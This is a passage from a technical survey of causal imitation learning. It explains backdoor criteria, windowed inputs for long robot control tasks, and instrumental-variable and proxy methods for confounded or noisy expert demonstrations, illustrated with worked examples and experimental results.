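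A negative result has two limits. Bareinboim and colleagues claim that the criterion is necessary only when each decision may use every earlier variable in the diagram. If the finished robot will lack some of the laboratory's sensors, admissible inputs still guarantee a match, but the theorem no longer shows that imitation is impossible without them. The criterion also ignores the recorded probabilities. Kumor and colleagues leave aside methods that use them, as surrogates do for a single decision, because these methods can take a lot of computation.

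### How much the choice of inputs matters

To compare ways of choosing inputs, Kumor and colleagues used four small diagrams, each with two actions. They generated 10,000 random models for each diagram, with variables that take a limited number of values, and cloned the expert using inputs chosen by four rules:

- all recorded variables available at the time of the action
- those available variables that directly influence the expert's action
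- the inputs that pass the π-backdoor test for each action separately
- the inputs that pass the sequential π-backdoor test

The table gives the average absolute gap between the expert's expected outcome and the clone's, in per cent.

| Diagram | All recorded | Expert's inputs | Separate tests | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra input misleads | 0.13 ± 0.18 | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |
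| The learner needs an input the expert ignored | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.25 | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.05 ± 0.03 |
| The second action can make up for the first | 0.26 ± 0.39 | 0.27 ± 0.40 | fails | 0.04 ± 0.03 |
| Imitation is impossible in general | 0.19 ± 0.29 | 0.19 ± 0.29 | fails | fails |

The conference paper, the technical report and the reprint by Bareinboim and colleagues all print these gaps with a percent sign, so if the outcome runs from 0 to 1, even the largest average gap is only about a quarter of a percentage point. The percent sign is probably correct. Without it, a clone with the right inputs would miss the expert's result by 4 or 5 percentage points on average, which is a lot for what Kumor and colleagues describe as sampling fluctuation.

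The separate tests do as well as the sequential test on the first two diagrams. The sequential test has an advantage only on the third, where the separate tests wrongly indicate that imitation is impossible. On that diagram, both of the simpler rules miss the expert's result by more than six times as much as the sequential test does. The spread of their errors is larger than the average error, so a minority of models probably account for much of the error.

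Cloning caused a slightly smaller loss on the fourth diagram, where imitation is impossible in general, than on the third, where the right inputs would have made imitation exact. A failed test does not predict a large loss in a typical model. But in the coin-toss model, which Kumor and colleagues designed to make the learner fail, the loss was half of the expert's score.

They also tested the method on continuous data from highD, the recordings of German motorways used in the single-decision experiment. They trained a separate neural network for each action and each choice of inputs. Testing each action separately found no admissible inputs, so they compared the three remaining rules for choosing inputs. Networks with inputs from the sequential test came close to the expert's performance, while those that used all recorded variables or only the expert's inputs gave biased results. As in the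 earlier experiment, they used an adversarial causal model and altered the recordings to fit it, so the size of the bias doesn't indicate how large it would be in ordinary traffic.

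## Applying the test to long control tasks

Every diagram in that comparison had two actions. A simulated robot walking through a maze chooses new joint torques at every time step, and an episode can last a thousand steps or more. The sequential π-backdoor criterion still applies, but FindOx has to search a diagram with thousands of variables. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim found that the search took 7.1 seconds for a one-step task and 14,854 seconds (just over four hours) for a 2,000-step task.

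A designer could tolerate a four-hour search, since it runs only once. The size of the resulting conditioning set is a harder problem. If the expert's action may depend on everything that came before it, the set grows with every step. One robot in the experiments has 35 recorded numbers per step, so late in an episode its policy could need tens of thousands of inputs.

### A window that slides along the diagram

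Tagor and colleagues replace the full history with a window of the last k steps. They make two assumptions:

- Influence reaches back at most k steps, including influence through hidden confounders.
- The structure repeats, so every stretch of k steps has the same arrows as every other.

In the first stage of their procedure, the designer draws a short diagram of k + 1 steps with the outcome at the end and runs FindOx on it. If FindOx leaves out any action, the procedure stops and reports that imitation is impossible. Otherwise it returns an input set for each action. In the second stage, the designer rewrites these inputs as time lags, such as "the position one step ago", drops any lag longer than k, and uses the same pattern throughout the full task. The policy's input then has a fixed size, so one network can handle the whole episode.

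The correctness theorem states that if both assumptions hold and the input sets pass the sequential π-backdoor criterion on the short diagram, the transferred sets pass it on the full diagram. The proof covers two kinds of backdoor path from an action to the outcome. If a path goes back beyond the window, the inputs block it. Any other path has to leave the window forwards to reach the outcome, and up to that point it matches a path in the short diagram that the inputs block.

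The first assumption is stronger than a limit on the length of each arrow. It also covers everything that chains of two-headed arrows link to a variable, along with the direct causes of those linked variables. Tagor and colleagues show why with an example in which O is an observation, X is an action, and the policy is choosing X10:

X10 ↔ X9 ← X8 → O9 ↔ O10 ↔ Y

A window of one step is not enough here, even though no arrow spans more than one step. X9, O9 and O10 are all colliders, so using them as inputs opens the path. Only X8 could block it, and X8 is two steps back.

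They conclude that a window of two steps solves the problem. It does block this path, but in their example the two-headed arrows continue back to the first step, which leaves a longer path open:

X10 ↔ X9 ↔ X8 ← X7 → O8 ↔ O9 ↔ O10 ↔ Y

Conditioning on a window of three steps still leaves a longer path open through the hidden influences. If these influences link every step to the next, the policy has to condition on the whole history. Tagor and colleagues list slowly drifting conditions and persistent hidden goals among the cases their method does not cover.

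### Training on the chosen inputs

The learner can clone the expert on the windowed inputs, but over a long task its small errors add up and carry it into situations the demonstrations don't cover. Other methods reduce this problem by letting the learner practise.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt adversarial imitation, the kind of method that de Haan and colleagues tried on Hopper. They start from the worst case, as the inverse method for a single decision did:

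ν = min over π of max over M of (E[Y] − E[Y | do(π)])

M ranges over the models that fit the diagram, the recordings and whatever the designer knows about the reward. If ν is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the expert in all of them. Nobody could search through every such model, but with suitable inputs the learner's expected outcome reduces to

E[Y | do(π)] = Σ r(x, z) ρ(x, z), summing over x and z.

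Here r(x, z) is the expected outcome for given actions and inputs, and ρ(x, z), the occupancy measure, describes how often the policy produces them. The function r is unknown, but it is the same for the learner and the expert. If the learner reproduces the expert's occupancy measure, it gets the expert's expected outcome whatever r is. To do this, the learner adjusts its policy until a second network, trained to tell the expert's inputs and actions from the learner's, can no longer distinguish them.

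The formula requires minimal input sets, meaning sets that fail the test if anything is removed. An extra input that is harmless in cloning can make the formula wrong. In one two-action example, the first action passes the test with either one input or none, but the formula is valid only with none.

Before the general method existed, Ruan and colleagues also used a small window in a simulated driving task with no fixed end. They applied the criterion one step at a time, so the policy received the current observation, the previous observation and the previous action. With these inputs, their adversarial learner matched the expert and did better than methods that used only the current observation.

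Adversarial imitation needs fresh practice for every update. In a large maze, the learner also has to get most of the way to the goal before it can learn anything about the last part of the route. Tagor and colleagues therefore turn to soft Q-learning, which can reuse old experience. A Q-function estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given situation, and "soft" means that the learner gets a bonus for keeping its actions varied. They adapt two existing methods:

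- Causal SQIL gives a reward r of 1 to every step in the demonstrations and 0 to every step the learner takes itself, then trains on equal numbers of both. It moves Q(z, x) towards r + γ[Q(z′, x′) − α log π(x′ | z′)], where z′ and x′ are the next inputs and action, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of the bonus. One of the learner's own steps can therefore gain value if it leads back to situations in the demonstrations.
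- Causal IQ-Learn does not assign rewards in advance. It looks for a Q-function whose implied reward, Q(z, x) − γV(z′), makes the expert's behaviour look good, where V is the value of the next situation.

As with cloning, only the inputs change. Tagor and colleagues do not prove that soft Q-learning on the windowed inputs matches the expert.

### Bounds when no input set passes

If a hidden influence directly affects both the expert's action and what happens next, there may be no set of inputs that passes the test. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines what can still be learned from the recordings in this case. In a standard Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state, the action and fresh noise. In the paper's version, the expert's action also depends on that noise.

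Suppose an expert driver brakes in 70% of the moments when the traffic is in a certain state, and the gap to the next car stays safe in 80% of those. What would happen if a learner always braked in that state? The recordings answer this for the 70% of moments when the expert would have braked too. In the other 30%, braking might always keep the gap safe or never do so. The probability of a safe gap is therefore at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and at most 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86. In general,

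P(s′ | s, x) P(x | s) ≤ P(s′ | s, do(x)) ≤ P(s′ | s, x) P(x | s) + 1 − P(x | s).

The same bounds apply to the expected reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner then looks for the policy that does best relative to the expert under the least favourable values within the bounds.

| The hidden noise links the action to | What the learner can do |
|---|---|
| neither the reward nor the next state | use ordinary adversarial imitation |
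| the reward only | weight the adversarial signal by P(x \| s), how often the expert chose that action |
| the next state only | train against the worst state changes that the bounds allow |
| both | nothing with a guarantee |

In the last case, Ruan and colleagues prove that if every combination of values has a positive probability in the recordings, there is a model that fits the recordings in which every possible policy performs worse than the expert.

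The two middle rows offer a guarantee only when the worst-case gap between expert and learner is zero or less, which is hard to satisfy. In the worst case for a single decision where the noise affects the reward, an action earns a reward only when the expert would also have chosen it. If the expert sometimes chooses each action and every action has a positive recorded reward, the learner always earns less than the expert. In a longer task, the learner can make up the difference only by reaching valuable states more often than the expert, so the designer has to know enough about the reward to say which states are valuable.

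In 1,000 random models with both kinds of confounding, learners consistently did worse than the expert. When only one kind was present, the new methods did better than cloning and ordinary adversarial imitation in a driving task with hidden road conditions and in simulated treatment decisions based on intensive-care records.

### Mazes with a misleading compass

Tagor and colleagues tested the windowed inputs on altered versions of maze tasks from OGBench, a public benchmark. In AntMaze, a simulated ant-like robot with eight powered joints has 1,000 steps to reach a goal while hidden gusts of wind push it. The expert's inputs include the direction its body is facing, while the learner instead gets readings from a compass that the wind disturbs. In HumanoidMaze, a humanoid with 21 powered joints has 2,000 steps. Hidden tremors replace the wind, and the learner gets readings from a vibration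 sensor instead of the body's velocity.

The causal methods leave out the compass or vibration sensor, and the non-causal methods use every available input. The expert is also a trained policy, and its inputs do not include the wind or the tremors, so it often fails too. For the final test, the experimenters changed the distribution of the wind and tremors. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each policy reached the goal.

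| | AntMaze-Medium | AntMaze-Large | HumanoidMaze-Medium | HumanoidMaze-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Causal cloning | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Causal adversarial | 74.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| Non-causal cloning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Non-causal adversarial | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
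| Non-causal SQIL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Non-causal IQ-Learn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

In both ant mazes, every method that used the compass failed completely. But leaving it out was not enough to ensure good performance on the harder tasks. Causal cloning achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate in AntMaze-Medium, 71.2% in AntMaze-Large and 30.8% in HumanoidMaze-Medium. Causal adversarial imitation achieved 84.6%, 13.1% and zero in the same mazes. The two soft Q-learning methods performed better on the harder tasks.

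The results on HumanoidMaze-Large hardly distinguish the methods. Each learner had only 100 test episodes there, compared with 1,000 elsewhere. The best causal methods succeeded eight times and non-causal cloning succeeded five times. The expert also reached the goal in only 7% of episodes, so the learners had little successful behavior to imitate.

Another experiment varied how far the wind turns the compass from the true direction. The causal methods don't receive the compass reading, so their task was the same in every column. The table shows success rates in AntMaze-Medium, in per cent.

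| Compass disturbance | 15% | 50% | 85% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal cloning | 80.6 | 81.1 | 81.6 | 77.9 |
| Non-causal cloning | 47.7 | 30.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Causal adversarial | 76.6 | 83.4 | 79.5 | 74.1 |
| Non-causal adversarial | 80.5 | 40.0 | 38.4 | 0.0 |
| Causal SQIL | 86.5 | 87.8 | 82.6 | 90.7 |
| Non-causal SQIL | 80.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the disturbance is slight, the compass still indicates direction fairly well, and using it does little harm. Non-causal adversarial imitation even did better than its causal version. But in AntMaze-Large, the best non-causal method reached only 21.2% at the 15% setting, compared with 51.8% for causal SQIL.

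The causal rows also show how much results vary from one training run to another. In AntMaze-Large, the four rates for causal IQ-Learn ranged from 46.8% to 58.9%, and only the highest beats the expert's 55.9%. Tagor and colleagues report that their methods sometimes surpass the expert, but a lucky run could explain that.

The main experiments used a window of 10 steps for the ant and 2 for the humanoid. When the experimenters varied the window length k in AntMaze-Large, values from 1 to 10 worked best. Most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps. At 100 steps, soft Q-learning collapsed, but cloning still did well. If the non-causal methods saw only the current step, as the description of their inputs suggests, the lack of history may explain some of their deficit. It cannot explain the collapse in the table above, because only the compass changes between columns.

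Applied strictly, the windowed test should have rejected the ant mazes, because the direction the ant is facing influences both the expert's action and where the ant goes next, and the learner has no input that blocks this path. Tagor and colleagues accept that the hidden direction rules out exact imitation, but argue that the remaining inputs carry enough information to come close. The first assumption is also doubtful here, because an early action turns the ant, the ant keeps its new direction, and the expert may still be responding to it well over ten steps later. The results therefore support leaving out the compass as a rule of thumb, but they do not test the theorem.

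### When the environment changes

During training, when the wind had the same distribution as in the demonstrations, the non-causal versions of adversarial imitation, SQIL and IQ-Learn earned nearly the same returns as the causal versions, and sometimes higher ones. Their returns collapsed only when the wind changed. But the π-backdoor criterion compares the learner with the expert in an unchanged environment, where the compass did no visible harm.

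Tagor and colleagues give a small example that lets us calculate both effects. A robot at a junction can take an exposed path, which succeeds unless the wind blows, or a sheltered path, which succeeds three times in four. The wind blows in a quarter of the demonstrations, so the two paths are equally good. The expert takes whichever path it is facing, which is the sheltered one two-thirds of the time. The learner cannot see which path it is facing, and its compass shows the correct one in calm air and the wrong one in wind. The table gives each policy's probability of success.

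| Policy | Wind in ¼ of cases, as in training | Wind in ¾ of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone without the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone with the compass | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Always follow the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |
| Always take the sheltered path | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Given the inputs it receives, each clone chooses each path as often as the expert did. A network that returned only the expert's most likely action would always follow the compass if it had one, and would otherwise always take the sheltered path. The losses in the first column are the kind the criterion is meant to predict, and they are small enough to miss in a noisy evaluation. The losses in the second column are larger because a compass reading no longer means what it did in the demonstrations. Giving some readings more weight in training would not help, since the expert's most likely action for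 each reading would stay the same.

A network that always takes the sheltered path beats the expert in strong wind, but only by luck. If the expert had faced the exposed path more often, the same kind of network would always have taken that path and succeeded in a quarter of cases.

The clone without the compass continues to match the expert for a reason that applies more widely. An admissible set works in every model that fits the diagram, and the windier junction is one of those models. There, the matching policy is the expert's P(x | z) in the new conditions. The old clone still has the right policy as long as the change has not altered P(x | z). A designer can check this by adding a node to the diagram for the change, drawing an arrow from it to whatever changes, and testing whether the inputs d-separate the new node from the expert's action. At the junction, the path is

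change → wind → compass ← direction faced → action,

and it is closed unless the compass is among the inputs.

This check is separate from the π-backdoor test, and an input can pass one and fail the other. If the wind disturbed the compass but had no effect on whether either path succeeded, the compass would pass the π-backdoor test. But in the stronger wind, a clone that used the compass would take the sheltered path 59% of the time, compared with 67% for the expert, so the clone and the expert would get different results unless the paths were equally good.

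In the ant mazes, the wind both pushes the robot and disturbs the compass. If it also turns the robot, the expert acts differently for the same values of the learner's inputs, so even the causal policies are not guaranteed to match the expert in the new wind. Their success also depended on knowing which sensor to leave out. Tagor and colleagues designed the environments and gave the causal methods the true diagram.

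They conclude that confounding cannot be diagnosed during training, but their results show this only for evaluations under the training conditions. Turning the compass in a simulator would be a direct test, like the one that exposed π0's reliance on camera position.

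## Unrecorded noise in the expert's actions and in the sensors

In the ant mazes, leaving out the compass protected the learner from much of the hidden wind's effect. That remedy is not available if the wind pushes the expert off its intended course and the recordings show only the course it took, because the wind then affects both the action the learner copies and the state the learner needs as an input.

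In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study this problem when the same noise affects more than one action. Their main example is a pilot trying to fly a quadcopter in a straight line. A gust turns the craft left of the intended heading, so it drifts left. The gust is still blowing a moment later, so it also turns the next recorded heading left. In the recordings, being left of the line is therefore correlated with steering left, even though the pilot always tries to steer back towards the line. A clone learns some of this correlation, so it corrects too little or even steers further away.

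This problem also has sources other than wind. Operating costs disturb the recorded price in the same way in the earlier airline pricing example, and software that assists a person at the controls can alter the command before it is recorded.

In symbols, the model is

```
s_t = T(s_(t−1), a_(t−1))
a_t = π_E(s_t) + u_t + u_(t−1)
```

Here s is the state, a is the recorded action, π_E(s) is the action the expert intends in state s, and T gives the next state. The hidden gusts u are independent of one another and average zero, and each one affects two successive actions. Writing out the previous action in the first line gives

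```
s_t = T(s_(t−1), π_E(s_(t−1)) + u_(t−1) + u_(t−2))
```

so the gust u_(t−1) influences both the current state and the current action.

Behavioural cloning with a squared-error loss estimates E[a | s], the average recorded action in moments when the state happened to be s. The learner needs E[a | do(s)], the average action if somebody placed the craft in state s, whatever the wind had been doing. Because the gusts average zero, this second quantity is simply π_E(s). The two differ by the average gust that accompanies each state:

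E[a | s] = π_E(s) + E[u_(t−1) | s].

The last term would be zero if each gust affected only one action, because the craft's position would then carry no information about the gust affecting the current action. It would also be zero if the noise changed only the recorded action and did not move the craft.

### A pilot who corrects half of each error

The equations determine how large the effect is once we choose numbers for them. The following example is a derivation of that kind and does not appear in the paper. Let s be the craft's distance to the right of its line, and suppose the pilot tries to remove half of it at every step:

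```
a_t = −0.5 s_t + u_t + u_(t−1)
s_(t+1) = s_t + a_t = 0.5 s_t + u_t + u_(t−1)
```

Each gust has a variance of 1. The gust u_(t−1) enters s_t with a coefficient of 1, so their covariance is also 1. The long-run variance V of the state then satisfies

V = 0.25 V + 2 + 2 × 0.5 × 1,

which gives V = 4. The slope that a regression of the action on the state will find is

Cov(a_t, s_t) / V = (−0.5 × 4 + 1) / 4 = −0.25.

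The clone therefore corrects a quarter of each error, while the pilot corrected half. A quarter is the exact value for unlimited data, so more demonstrations would not help. Recording on calmer days would not help either, because weaker gusts reduce the covariance and the variance in the same proportion. More generally, if the pilot corrects any fraction k of the error, the clone learns to correct k/2.

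When the clone flies in the same wind, the variance of its position is 8, twice the pilot's. In still air, it returns to the line more slowly than the pilot, with 32% of an initial error left after four steps, compared with 6%. Swamy and colleagues suggest that such noise could explain why some cloned policies keep repeating an action, but they dispute that hidden variables played any part in de Haan and colleagues' cases.

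### The previous state as an instrument

Economists have a standard remedy for hidden noise that affects both an input and an outcome. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, illustrates it with airline tickets. Ticket prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a learning algorithm may conclude that raising prices increases sales. Fuel prices also affect ticket prices, but they do not affect how many people want to fly. An analyst can therefore estimate how ticket prices affect sales by using only the price changes caused by fuel.

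The fuel price is an instrument in this example. An instrument has to meet three conditions:

- It is independent of the hidden noise.
- It affects the outcome only through the input.
- It is associated with the input.

For the cloned pilot, the input is the current state and the outcome is the recorded action. Swamy and colleagues use the previous state, s_(t−1), as the instrument. Older gusts affect s_(t−1), but the two gusts that affect the current action do not, and s_(t−1) helps determine the current state. The previous action would fail the first condition because it includes u_(t−1).

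The second condition is an assumption about the expert. If a pilot judges the craft's speed by comparing its present position with its last one, the pilot is using the previous state directly, and the instrument is invalid unless the recorded state includes the speed.

The classical method is a two-stage regression. In the example, the covariance between successive states is 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3, so the first stage predicts the current state as 3/4 of the previous one. The second stage regresses the recorded action on that prediction. If the previous state is one unit further right, the current state is 0.75 units further right on average and the action is 0.375 units lower. The ratio is −0.5, which is the pilot's true rule. In a single formula,

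Cov(a_t, s_(t−1)) / Cov(s_t, s_(t−1)) = −1.5 / 3 = −0.5.

A ratio is not enough when the expert's rule is curved. The general requirement is a conditional moment restriction:

E[a_t − π(s_t) | s_(t−1)] = 0 for every value of s_(t−1).

Among all moments with the same previous state, the policy's average action must equal the average recorded action. The pilot's rule meets this requirement because subtracting it from the recorded actions leaves only gusts, which are independent of the previous state. The clone does not meet it, because its errors average −0.19 times the previous state, even though regression guarantees that they are uncorrelated with the current state.

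### DoubIL and ResiduIL

Swamy and colleagues offer two algorithms for finding a policy that satisfies the restriction. DoubIL requires a simulator and works in three steps:

1. Clone the expert in the ordinary way, which gives a biased policy.
2. Starting from each recorded state, let this policy act in the simulator several times, and note the next states.
3. Train a second policy so that its average action over those simulated states matches the action that the expert took next in the recordings.

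The simulated states contain fresh noise, not the gust that affected the recorded action, so the misleading link between state and action is gone. The first policy's bias does no harm, because the simulator needs actions as they really occurred, including the noise.

The averaging in the third step is essential. In the pilot example, an ordinary regression that paired each recorded action with a single simulated state would give a slope of −0.28, hardly better than plain cloning. The paper's short listing of the algorithm shows this kind of regression, but its experiments used an averaged loss with four or eight simulated states.

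ResiduIL needs only the recordings. It trains the policy π against a second network f, which receives the previous state and tries to predict the policy's error. The policy is trained to minimise, and the second network to maximise,

E[2(a_t − π(s_t)) f(s_(t−1)) − f(s_(t−1))²].

The best choice of f outputs the policy's average error for each previous state. The expression then equals the average square of those outputs, so it is zero only when the policy satisfies the moment restriction.

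Comparing either algorithm's policy with a plain clone also tests for correlated noise. With enough data, the clone's action minus the corrected policy's action equals E[u_(t−1) | s]. For the pilot this difference is 0.25 s, so a craft four units to the right has, on average, just met a gust of 1 to the right. A large difference suggests that the recordings contain correlated noise and shows the states where it matters most. However, the two policies will also differ if the instrument is invalid or one of the networks has trained badly.

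Swamy and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the learner can lose if the noise at deployment has the same distribution as in the recordings:

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ c κ ε T².

J is the total reward over T steps, with each step's reward between −1 and 1. ε measures how far the policy is from satisfying the moment restriction, and κ is the largest possible ratio of the policy's actual error to ε. κ is large when the instrument is weak. In the pilot example, successive states have a correlation of 0.75, so κ is 1/0.75, or about 1.33. The constant c depends on the noise and is ½ for a standard normal distribution.

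With these values and 1,000 steps, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.003, because the total rewards of two policies can never differ by more than 2,000, whatever ε is. The bound is more useful for showing what makes the problem hard than for predicting a score.

The experiments used three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, and running with the two-legged Half Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each of the expert's actions received fresh Gaussian noise plus the noise from the previous step, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the landing task, 3 for Half Cheetah and 2 for Ant. The paper plots the results of four runs without listing values. Both algorithms matched the expert's intended actions more closely than cloning did, and in the landing task their advantage was largest when there were few demonstrations. On the two robots, they nearly matched the expert's reward once they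 had enough data. The experimenters generated the noise from the same equations that the algorithms assume, so the results do not show how well those equations describe real wind.

### What the assumption of additive noise adds

The graphical test for one decision, the π-backdoor criterion, assumes that the learner takes over the action completely. Suppose the learner could do that here by cancelling the wind and drawing each action from the full distribution P(a | s), which for the pilot has a mean of −0.25 s and a variance of 1.75. The learner's position would then have a variance of 4, the same as the pilot's, because the copied noise would replace the wind.

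But wind still affects the real craft, and the learner controls only the intended action. The recordings do not contain that action, and no choice of inputs can make up for its absence. A causal diagram would show arrows from the pilot's intention and the wind to the recorded action, but it would not specify how the two combine. The instrument relies on the further assumption that a gust shifts the action by the same amount whatever the pilot intended. The gusts then average out among moments with the same previous state.

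If the wind instead strengthened or weakened the pilot's corrections, the noise would multiply the state. Because the noise and the state are correlated, their product would not average out. Swamy and colleagues note that without additive noise, an instrument gives only upper and lower bounds on the expert's rule.

Shao and colleagues apply the same assumption to a harder case, in which hidden noise may also affect the next state directly. A two-headed arrow then joins the action to the next state, and no conditioning set passes the test. Ruan and colleagues had proved that the recordings alone may not be enough to guarantee imitation in this case. Shao and colleagues avoid that result by assuming that the noise is additive and lasts a limited number of steps. They consider additive noise reasonable for wind acting on a drone, or for costs that add up to a price, but warn that medical data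 often violate this assumption.

### When a gust affects more than two actions

Suppose each gust in the pilot example affects three successive actions instead of two. The same kind of calculation then gives these slopes, where the true value is −0.50:

| | Plain cloning | State one step back as instrument | State two steps back as instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust affects two actions | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
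| Gust affects three actions | −0.16 | −0.34 | −0.50 |

With the longer gusts, the state one step back contains a gust that still affects the current action, so it is no longer a valid instrument. The state two steps back is valid but less closely related to the current state, and κ rises from 1.33 to 1.80. With the shorter gusts, where one step back is enough, using the state two steps back would double κ to 2.67, and the learner would need more demonstrations to estimate the rule equally well.

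Swamy and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated brick sliding on ice, where their upper limit on κ grew with the duration of the noise. The designer therefore has to know how long the noise lasts, but the recordings do not show this directly.

In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) look for a valid instrument in the data. They test earlier states one at a time, starting with the most recent. For each candidate, they fit a rule whose errors average zero at every value of that candidate. Even an invalid instrument may allow such a fit, so they also check whether anything else about the errors, such as their spread, varies with the candidate. They accept the first candidate that appears fully independent of the errors.

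The method fails when every relationship is linear and all the noise is Gaussian, because uncorrelated Gaussian variables are also independent. Zeng and colleagues prove that every candidate instrument then passes the test, whether or not it is valid. If the pilot's gusts were Gaussian and affected three actions, the search would stop at the state one step back and return a slope of −0.34. With unlimited data, the test separates valid from invalid instruments in linear models if some of the noise is non-Gaussian, and in nonlinear models under a technical condition on how the errors and the candidate vary together.

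In experiments on the same three simulated tasks, the noise affected between three and seven actions and followed one of seven distributions, including the Gaussian. With up to 50 expert trajectories, the method eventually chose the right instrument more than 80% of the time in every setting, and about 90% of the time on the two robots. Gaussian noise didn't prevent the method from working on the robots, presumably because their movements are far from linear.

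Policies trained with the chosen instrument did better than plain cloning, DoubIL and ResiduIL, the last two of which used the state one step back. But the accuracy figures do not distinguish between choosing a state that is too recent, which biases the policy, and choosing one that is merely older than necessary. Zeng and colleagues expect the method to do worse if the way the noise acts changes over time.

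### Noise and hidden context together

So far, the recordings have included everything the expert used. Shao and colleagues also allow for hidden context, which the expert knew and acted on but the recordings omit. The learner should try to infer this context, so it receives the history of states and actions as well as the current state. Plain cloning on that history would not work, because past actions reflect both the noise and the context.

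Their restriction is

E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_(t−k)] = 0,

where h_t is the history up to the current state and k is the noise horizon, or how many steps the noise lasts. The older history h_(t−k) serves as the instrument. Their algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a model that continues a history k steps forward, and then trains the policy on these generated histories in place of the recorded ones. They divide the demonstrations into several parts, and when the policy trains on one part, the generated histories come from a model fitted to the other parts. This reduces the effect of the first model's errors on the policy.

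The limit on lost reward gains a second term:

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ T²(c ε ν + 2δ).

ν plays the part of κ, and δ measures how much the history leaves unknown about the context. Shao and colleagues prove that ν cannot fall as the noise lasts longer.

Because the instrument is part of the policy's own input, a policy could satisfy this restriction exactly by ignoring the last k steps and predicting the average action from the older history alone. Unless the designer excludes such policies, ν is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A robot that reacted only to old observations would probably run badly, so the experimental results suggest that training usually produced a better policy.

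Those experiments used 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. In the ticket-pricing task, cloning earned about as little as a random policy, and giving it the history made almost no difference. ResiduIL, which dealt with the noise but not the context, did better, and DML-IL did best. But when the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL lost most of its advantage over ResiduIL. The context changed about every 30 steps, so a history that ended 20 steps earlier gave little information about its current value.

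The order was the same on three simulated robots, where the hidden context was a target speed that varied during each run. The experimenters rescaled the recorded positions according to the target speed to make it easier to infer. The choice of algorithm for solving the restriction also mattered. On Ant, two established alternatives did only slightly better than cloning, which Shao and colleagues attribute mainly to unstable training and the large number of inputs.

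### Sensors that misread the state

Noise can also enter through the sensors. A car measures its speed well, but it estimates the road's grip from signs such as wheel slip, and those readings vary with the vehicle and the weather. An experienced driver adjusts to the grip they felt a moment ago, but the recordings contain only an unreliable measurement of it.

Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, ask what to learn from such recordings if the policy will run under different conditions. A clone that uses the measurement depends on the sensor's errors keeping the same pattern. If drivers go slowly on slippery roads, a clone that leaves the measurement out learns to treat low speed as a sign of poor grip, even where cars are slow for other reasons.

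Their method, CausIL, aims for a different policy, one that chooses the action the expert would take most often in each observed state if someone set that state from outside while grip varied as it does across roads in general. To find this action, CausIL uses the unreliable measurement and the previous observed state as proxies for the hidden variable. Unlike an instrument, which must be independent of the hidden noise, a proxy is useful because it carries information about the hidden variable.

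For example, suppose a road is slippery 30% of the time, the grip sensor is right 80% of the time, and a driver going slowly brakes gently exactly when the road is slippery.

| | Road slippery (hidden) | Sensor reads "slippery" | Driver brakes gently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow now, slow a moment ago | 90% | 74% | 90% |
| Slow now, fast a moment ago | 60% | 56% | 60% |
| All moments, at any speed | 30% | 38% | not comparable |

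The learner does not see the first column of figures, but it can find the combination of the two upper rows that reproduces the sensor's overall reading. That combination is twice the second row minus the first (2 × 56 − 74 = 38). It also reproduces the hidden grip, because the sensor's errors depend only on the grip. In the braking column, it gives 2 × 60 − 90 = 30. If somebody set the car's speed to slow at random, the driver would therefore brake gently 30% of the time, and CausIL's policy brakes normally.

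With more categories, the calculation becomes a matrix formula:

P(A | do(s)) = P(A | Z, s) P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ P(W).

A is the action, s the current state, Z the previous state and W the measurement. The inverse exists only if the proxies distinguish all the values of the hidden variable. Even then, a poor sensor makes the estimate sensitive to sampling error. If the grip sensor were right only 51% of the time, its three readings would be 50.8%, 50.2% and 49.6%, and the learner would need a great many recordings to tell them apart. For continuous measurements, Bo and Ghassami replace the matrices with a function, which they fit by training two models against each other, much as ResiduIL does.

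When conditions stay the same, CausIL's policy imitates the driver less accurately than an ordinary clone. The driver in the example brakes gently in at least 60% of the moments when the car is slow, so a clone that does the same agrees with the driver more often than CausIL does. Bo and Ghassami accept that ordinary cloning on the measurements is often sensible under stable conditions. CausIL's advantage is that it needs the sensor only during training, so a later change in the sensor's calibration cannot make the finished policy choose wrong actions. A change in how speed relates to grip cannot do so either, provided that slippery roads remain as common as before.

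In simulations with up to 1,000 training examples, the clone that used the measurement became less accurate when the sensor changed, and the clone that ignored it became less accurate when the relation between the observed and hidden states changed. CausIL remained stable in both cases. A second test used hourly records from intensive-care patients, with blood lactate as the hidden variable. The records did not include treatments, so the experimenters used a rule to generate the expert's actions. They also generated the unreliable lactate measurements. They scored each policy by how often it disagreed with the rule, so the test did not measure how patients would fare.

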